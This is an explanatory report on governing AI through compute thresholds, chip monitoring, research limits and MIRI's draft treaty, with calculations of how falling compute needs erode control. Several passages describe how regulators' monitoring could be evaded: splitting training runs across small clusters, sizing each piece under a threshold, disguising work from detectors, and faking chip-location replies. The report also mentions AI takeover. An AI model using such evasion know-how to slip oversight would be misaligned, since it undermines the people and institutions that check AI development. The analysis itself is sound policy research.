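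The company had already circulated a draft bill to a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, explained that the Commerce Department, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment, would ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes his explanation and objects that the draft would override state laws without providing a very strong federal standard in exchange.

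A court case of this kind would begin with evidence about a model's abilities and safeguards. If lawmakers combined it with the June framework, 10^25 FLOP would help determine which developers must submit to tests, but crossing that threshold wouldn't by itself stop a model. This use of the threshold is close to the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommended. A regulator would still have to lower the threshold often enough to include the models that need testing.

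## Whether compute can remain a point of control (2023–2026)

Governments can keep lowering a compute threshold only while they can still monitor the hardware that reaches it. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that better algorithms could eventually push the necessary threshold too low for them to do this. But according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), better algorithms also help whoever has the most computers, which may give society time to prepare.

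### The argument that control must fail

Barnett works at MIRI and starts from the kind of agreement his colleagues have drafted. States would ban training runs above a set amount of compute and move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, leaving small clusters unmonitored. This works only if training a dangerous model takes more compute than the threshold allows and more than an unmonitored cluster can supply.

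Better algorithms undermine both conditions. Once a dangerous model takes less compute than the threshold, governments have to lower the threshold. They also have to monitor small clusters once those are enough to produce such a model, and each further gain extends the monitoring to cheaper and more common machines. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough.

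American export limits on computers lost their purpose when ordinary machines became powerful enough for dangerous uses. In AI, ordinary machines are becoming more powerful, and the compute that dangerous uses require is also falling.

A rough calculation shows how soon this could happen. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and a year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. A hundred H100s that run for a year at 40% of full speed therefore perform

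100 × 10^15 × 0.40 × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so a cluster of 100 would cost roughly $3 million. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today needs about 79 times the compute this cluster supplies in a year. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a year of the cluster's compute will be enough after ln 79 ÷ ln g years. The table gives the result for four published rates and for other cluster sizes.

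| Cluster, running for a year | Total FLOP | Years at 3x | Years at 6x | Years at 16x | Years at 60x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 100 H100s | 1.3 × 10^24 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 16 H100s | 2.0 × 10^23 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 1 H100 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 8.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

These are the dates when a year-long run could begin, so the finished model would arrive a year later. Cheaper chips would bring the dates forward for anyone with a fixed budget. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, $3 million would be enough after about three years instead of four at the 3x rate.

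### What the dates assume

The calculation treats the yearly rate as constant, although researchers measured all four rates on past models and disagree widely about them. The fastest rates also include models trained on the answers of stronger ones. A small group can't train on the answers of a model that its developer keeps private, so those rates may not apply to the most dangerous capabilities.

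The calculation also assumes that a small cluster benefits from new methods as much as a large one. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the historical gain appeared only at large scale. If the yearly gain for small clusters were the square root of the headline rate, every date in the table would be twice as far away. A hundred H100s would then need eight years at a headline rate of 3x.

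Pilz and colleagues note that training a large model takes skilled engineers as well as compute, and that a shortage of good data could hold some developers back.

The dates would be too late if a developer connected several small clusters and trained one model on all of them. Ten clusters of 100 H100s each would perform 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year and catch up in 1.9 years at the 3x rate. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 newsletter article, points out that evaders can use a compute threshold for data-centre customers to work out exactly how small to make each piece.

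Splitting a training run across sites is difficult because the sites must keep exchanging changes to billions of parameters, and the speed of light limits how quickly they can do so. According to the newsletter, training was unlikely ever to spread over millions of home computers. But almost every AI company and university would benefit from better methods, so they have a reason to keep working on the problem. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that a split run would produce.

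Barnett wants governments to act before a dangerous model exists, because afterwards they would have to control its use as well. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the largest open models fill about one terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and no state could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

He concedes that nobody knows how to recognise the point at which control becomes impossible, and concludes that governments should act early. That is a reasonable precaution when mistakes are irreversible. But the same reasoning would have supported a very low threshold at any earlier date, including for models that turned out to be harmless, so a government can't use it to decide where to set the threshold.

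### Whether AI has a floor

The argument would be much weaker if AI had something like a critical mass, a minimum amount of compute that a dangerous capability would require however good the methods became. Nobody has found one. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, even with today's methods. Past improvements don't show where progress would stop. According to Pilz and colleagues, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021 because algorithms improved and hardware became cheaper.

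People sometimes look to the human brain for a natural minimum. In a 2020 report for the American foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 FLOP/s was probably enough to match what a brain does, with plausible values from about 10^13 to 10^17. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used such estimates to forecast AI progress. Thirty years last about 10^9 seconds, so a brain's computation up to that age comes to

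10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP,

or anywhere from 10^22 to 10^26 across Carlsmith's range.

This is weak evidence of a minimum. It suggests that roughly that much computation can be enough to learn what an adult knows, but not that this much is required. A computer program might need less because it could use methods that neurons can't. The figure could also be too low for a machine, because it leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain before the person was born.

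Existing models fall on both sides of the figure. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about twenty times the central estimate for a human, and still did many things worse than people. Pilz and colleagues cite a figure of only about 10^20 FLOP for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Such a specialised tool might help with biological weapons without matching a person at anything else. Any floor would therefore probably differ by capability.

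A hundred H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in less than ten months, so even a floor at that level would not keep compute usable as a point of control. With a floor at 10^26 FLOP, the same cluster would need 79 years. Carlsmith's range includes both values, so it leaves open whether small clusters will ever be enough.

### Access and performance effects

The reply from Pilz and colleagues accepts that requirements keep falling but asks who benefits. They write a model's performance p as a function of the money i that a developer spends on training:

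p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here the function f_h converts money into operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while f_a converts operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. Progress in either lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more people can afford it (the access effect). It also lets the same money buy a better model (the performance effect). Aaron Tucker and colleagues had already described both effects for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020).

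Suppose a large company trains with 10^26 FLOP and a smaller developer with 10^24, and the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. The smaller developer can match the large company's present capability after about 2.6 years. By then, even without buying more chips, the large company can train a model that would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods. If it also quadruples its training compute each year, its compute advantage over the smaller developer grows from 100-fold to about 3,500-fold in that time.

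New capabilities, including dangerous ones, should therefore appear first at a few large companies. A government that watches those companies can learn about a danger before it spreads. The largest developers may also be pulling further ahead. Pilz and colleagues report that AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and that leading developers had become reluctant to publish their methods. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about either for GPT-4 in 2023.

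How much warning this gives depends on the rate of progress. If the leader has R times as much compute as a follower and both use the same methods, the follower is behind by

delay = ln R ÷ ln g years.

| Leader's compute compared with the follower's | 3x a year | 6x a year | 16x a year | 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 5 times | 1.5 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |

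Faster progress shortens the delay even if the leader keeps its whole advantage in compute. The delay disappears if the leader publishes its model's parameters or a spy steals them.

Compute still matters after training because every copy of a model needs chips to run on. If one copy needs eight chips, an attacker with 100 chips can run twelve copies, while a company with 100,000 chips can run 12,500. Pilz and colleagues think defenders could use this advantage even when their models are no better than the attackers'. Some kinds of harm also require many copies running at once, which gives governments another reason to watch large clusters.

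Monitoring such use has the same weakness as monitoring training. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that better algorithms will also reduce the amount of compute a highly capable model uses, which inspectors might rely on to recognise it. A detector set for today's models would then miss equally capable ones later.

### Dangers that defence can and cannot answer

The reply from Pilz and colleagues applies best to software security. A company with the strongest model can search for flaws in widely used programs and help fix them before weaker models are able to exploit them, but the fixes have to reach users in that time.

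Suppose it takes 18 months to find the important flaws, write the fixes and get hospitals and power companies to install them. Against a group with a hundredth of the leader's compute, 18 months is fast enough at 3x, 6x or 16x a year but too slow at 60x. Against a state with a fifth of the leader's compute, it is slightly too slow even at 3x. The reply is therefore more convincing when the threat comes from criminals and small groups than when it comes from rival governments.

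Such a defence needs funding and access as well as a good model. Pilz and colleagues expect governments may have to pay for it, because companies might not build it on their own. Security software may need access to sensitive networks, and protection against AI-driven manipulation could require someone to monitor private messages.

The reply fails when a danger begins at a fixed level of capability and has no good defence. Biological weapons may be an example. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. How far ahead the leader is then hardly matters, because the danger depends on how many people have reached the necessary level, and the access effect keeps increasing that number.

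Governments could still control things other than compute, such as laboratory equipment or orders for synthetic DNA. A weapon maker needs these inputs too, and a better AI model doesn't necessarily change that.

Models that nobody can control would be a harder case. The leader couldn't safely use such a model for defence, and if the leader decided not to build one, other developers would still gain the ability to do so. A voluntary pause has the same problem, because it works only while few developers can continue. Pilz and colleagues concede that even global coordination and strict oversight of compute might not be enough for a long pause.

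The two papers therefore agree about dangers that have no defence, and differ mainly over how many there are. Barnett includes any model that could substantially speed up the development of a catastrophic successor. If he is right, many general-purpose models could become dangerous at a fixed level, and a defender's lead would help much less. If most harm comes instead from misuse that better software or policing can stop, the delay is valuable even though it is temporary.

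### Lowering or raising the threshold

Lawmakers could write a schedule into the law, for example by dividing the threshold by three every year. Companies could then plan ahead, and lawmakers would not need to vote again. But the schedule would have to assume a rate, and after two years the slowest and fastest published rates give thresholds that differ by a factor of 400. The law would miss dangerous models if the threshold fell too slowly and would cover hundreds of developers for no benefit if it fell too fast.

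*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts meet regularly to revise the threshold instead of changing it on a fixed schedule. They would use a broad set of capability tests and lower the threshold whenever a model matched an earlier model's performance with less compute. If the new model needed a fifth of the compute, for instance, they could divide the threshold by five.

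This replaces a forecast with a measurement, but the experts can respond only after someone has trained the more efficient model. They would also need an honest report of its training compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a substantial safety margin because the tests are still imprecise, but a margin would also cover more harmless models.

But cheaper chips also create pressure to raise a fixed threshold, because it covers more and more small firms. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically.

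A threshold set relative to the frontier, like the one Kumar and Manning tested, keeps covering the developers who are likely to find new capabilities first. But for a danger that appears at a fixed level of capability, the threshold moves the wrong way, rising while the compute needed to reach that level falls. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year and the compute needed falls to a third, the ratio between the threshold and the compute needed grows twelvefold each year.

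Counting rules can close some gaps without changing the compute threshold. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes that a distilled model's total include the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. A small model that learned from a 10^26 FLOP model would then count as more than 10^26 FLOP. The rule would work for companies that keep good records and report honestly, but it would be hard to apply to a developer who quietly collected answers from another company's model. It also wouldn't help inspectors find the hardware.

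### Testing models or counting money

Capability tests don't go out of date when training gets cheaper, but they come late. If a test shows that a finished model is dangerous, the developer already has the parameters and may already have lost a copy.

When rival states test each other's models, inspectors must also be sure that they are testing the model the other side uses. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running the tests in a protected part of the chip that runs only code both sides have approved. They doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined government, and warn that even if the chips were secure, tests for many important properties may not exist.

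Tests of revenue or research spending don't cover the developers Barnett worries about. A group that spent $3 million on a hundred H100s would be far below the $500 million revenue test in California's law or the $1 billion research test in Anthropic's proposal. These tests suit a government that wants to regulate the leaders during the delay, but they don't address what happens when it ends.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes regulating how AI companies allocate all their compute. Companies would log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals after an independent audit. In the paper's example, a company devotes 64% of its compute to research that improves capabilities and 19% to serving customers. The proposal would cap the research share at 15%.

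The cap applies to chip-hours across the company, so a developer can't avoid it by making each training run more efficient. It would also slow the experiments that produce better algorithms. But auditors would have to decide which research improves capabilities, and Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define that category precisely. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly accelerate AI progress, by one year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to arrange something more durable.

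### Monitoring chips instead of training runs

Regulators might also track the chips themselves, regardless of their use. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that the AI chip supply chain is even easier to monitor than the nuclear one. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the nuclear dual-use goods under export control, while only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips. He proposes letting countries import the most advanced chips only if they accept inspections, but concedes that major improvements in algorithms or in splitting training runs would weaken his case.

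Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres because a developer could spread a run over many sites. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting known data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. Servers around the world could later check a chip's location by sending it signals, since the time each reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. A thief who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the replies, so the chip would need strong protection against tampering.

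A chip's location doesn't show what it is being used for. One approach is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other, while their link to the outside is fast enough to send answers to users but too slow for a large training run shared across groups. Inspectors could also rerun parts of a declared job on trusted computers and check that no chip-hours are left unexplained.

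Ansari assesses 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. Some already work when data centres cooperate. In one experiment, software identified AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But researchers haven't tested it systematically against operators who try to disguise their work. The mechanisms that an international treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant counters that record a chip's operations, are the least developed.

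According to estimates that Ansari cites, such counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. At the 3x rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP after five and a half years and 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP after eight. About 19 H100s running for a year could supply the larger amount, and little more than one H100 could supply the smaller. By the time the counters are widespread, the clusters that matter might therefore be too small and numerous to inspect, and unmodified older chips would still be in use.

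The case for monitoring chips is stronger if governments begin with methods that already work. Barnett recommends tracking existing stocks, selling small customers remote access to computers instead of chips, and keeping chip production concentrated. These steps would reduce the number of private clusters and so delay the point when unmonitored hardware is enough. Customers would become more dependent on large cloud companies, and governments would learn more about who is computing what.

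### Limits on research into algorithms

A government could instead try to slow the improvements themselves. One way might be to restrict compute, because researchers need chips for experiments. Barnett tested this idea in a 2025 study by counting how many of the 36 inventions in his catalogue would have been possible under various compute caps.

The caps would have had to be extremely strict. A cap at GPT-2's training compute, which Belfield puts at 2 × 10^21 FLOP, would have ruled out only about half of the inventions, as would a cap of eight H100s per research group. A single H100 running at 40% of full speed can do as much computation as GPT-2's training took in about two months.

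A limit on total operations and a limit on hardware would stop different inventions. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations because they only reorganised existing calculations. One of these was ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training data and parameters among many chips, but it needed the combined speed of about 50 H100s. A cap of eight chips would therefore have stopped it even though a cap on operations would not. The method many language models use to cut text into tokens needed less than a tenth of the computing speed of one H100.

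Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He thinks American export controls are also unlikely to do so, because rival countries already have enough chips for the experiments needed for such progress. Researchers under a cap would also learn to use less compute. They might concentrate on methods that suit small models, and that shift would be the worst outcome for the regulator.

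If the compute needed for new inventions kept rising at its past rate until 2028, the typical invention would take about 1,000 H100s. It would also take about 10^24 FLOP, excluding inventions that need almost no computation. Caps at those levels might then slow progress, though many of the inventions that need the least compute would still be possible. This forecast extrapolates from a small number of inventions.

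Governments could also forbid certain research. Scher and colleagues consider this necessary because a steady threefold gain in efficiency each year would eventually make consumer computers dangerous. Sudden advances worry them more. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could make an agreement unenforceable with little warning.

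Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the AI research they would restrict, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. They point to existing limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research. But AI researchers work in many ordinary companies and universities, and the same discovery may improve both a medical tool and a dangerous model. Researchers could also move to a country that refuses to take part. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, interviews with people will reveal much less. Scher and colleagues call research restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, and defend them only as necessary to prevent superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at every mental task.

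### MIRI's draft treaty

The agreement that Scher and colleagues published for MIRI in November 2025 combines very low thresholds with chip monitoring and research limits. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce it worldwide, possibly for decades. Its main limits are:

- a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP
- approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP
- no cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities

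*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of eight treaty proposals, also notes that MIRI's draft would ban further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. This is the strictest limit among the four proposals that give a number. Al Ramiah and colleagues would set it at 10^25 FLOP, and proposals by Miotti and by Aguirre would set it at 10^27. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) records older suggestions ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP.

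MIRI deliberately set the treaty's training limit close to the compute used for existing models. It estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the treaty would forbid new training runs of that size. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues argue that the limit should be low because nobody knows where danger begins and a threshold set too high could be catastrophic.

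Because it permits small clusters, the treaty can't rely on hardware limits alone. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of full speed would pass the 10^22 monitoring threshold in about 18 days, with no inspector present. They would take almost five years to reach the 10^24 ban. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, after about a year and a half the same cluster could train, in a year-long run, a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP today. The research ban is meant to prevent such improvements. If it failed, the coalition would have to monitor clusters of a few chips.

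Distillation would be another weak point. By the earlier estimate, the further training of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model took less than 10^21 FLOP, which is below all the treaty's training limits. A ban on new large models would limit how much distillation could improve small ones, but developers could still distill the strongest models from before the treaty.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge large drawbacks. The world would lose benefits from better AI, companies and investors would lose money, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections might expose secrets, and a government could misuse its powers to monitor chips and researchers. They argue that unrestricted development carries a greater risk of both concentrated power and extinction. People who think those risks are small, or who expect defences to keep up, have much less reason to accept the drawbacks.

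They also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist, and propose to build up to it in stages, starting with transparency. The delay matters because their plan depends on dangerous models still needing large clusters to train. If a model that can automate AI research appears before the agreement is in place, the coalition would have to control the use of chips as well as training.

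Even a working treaty would leave the chips in place. A government that withdrew could use them for a large training run almost at once, so its breakout time might be short. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could extend that time to a decade or more, but it would end most of the everyday AI services that the treaty tries to preserve. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips and rely on inspectors to notice a violation and other governments to stop it in time.
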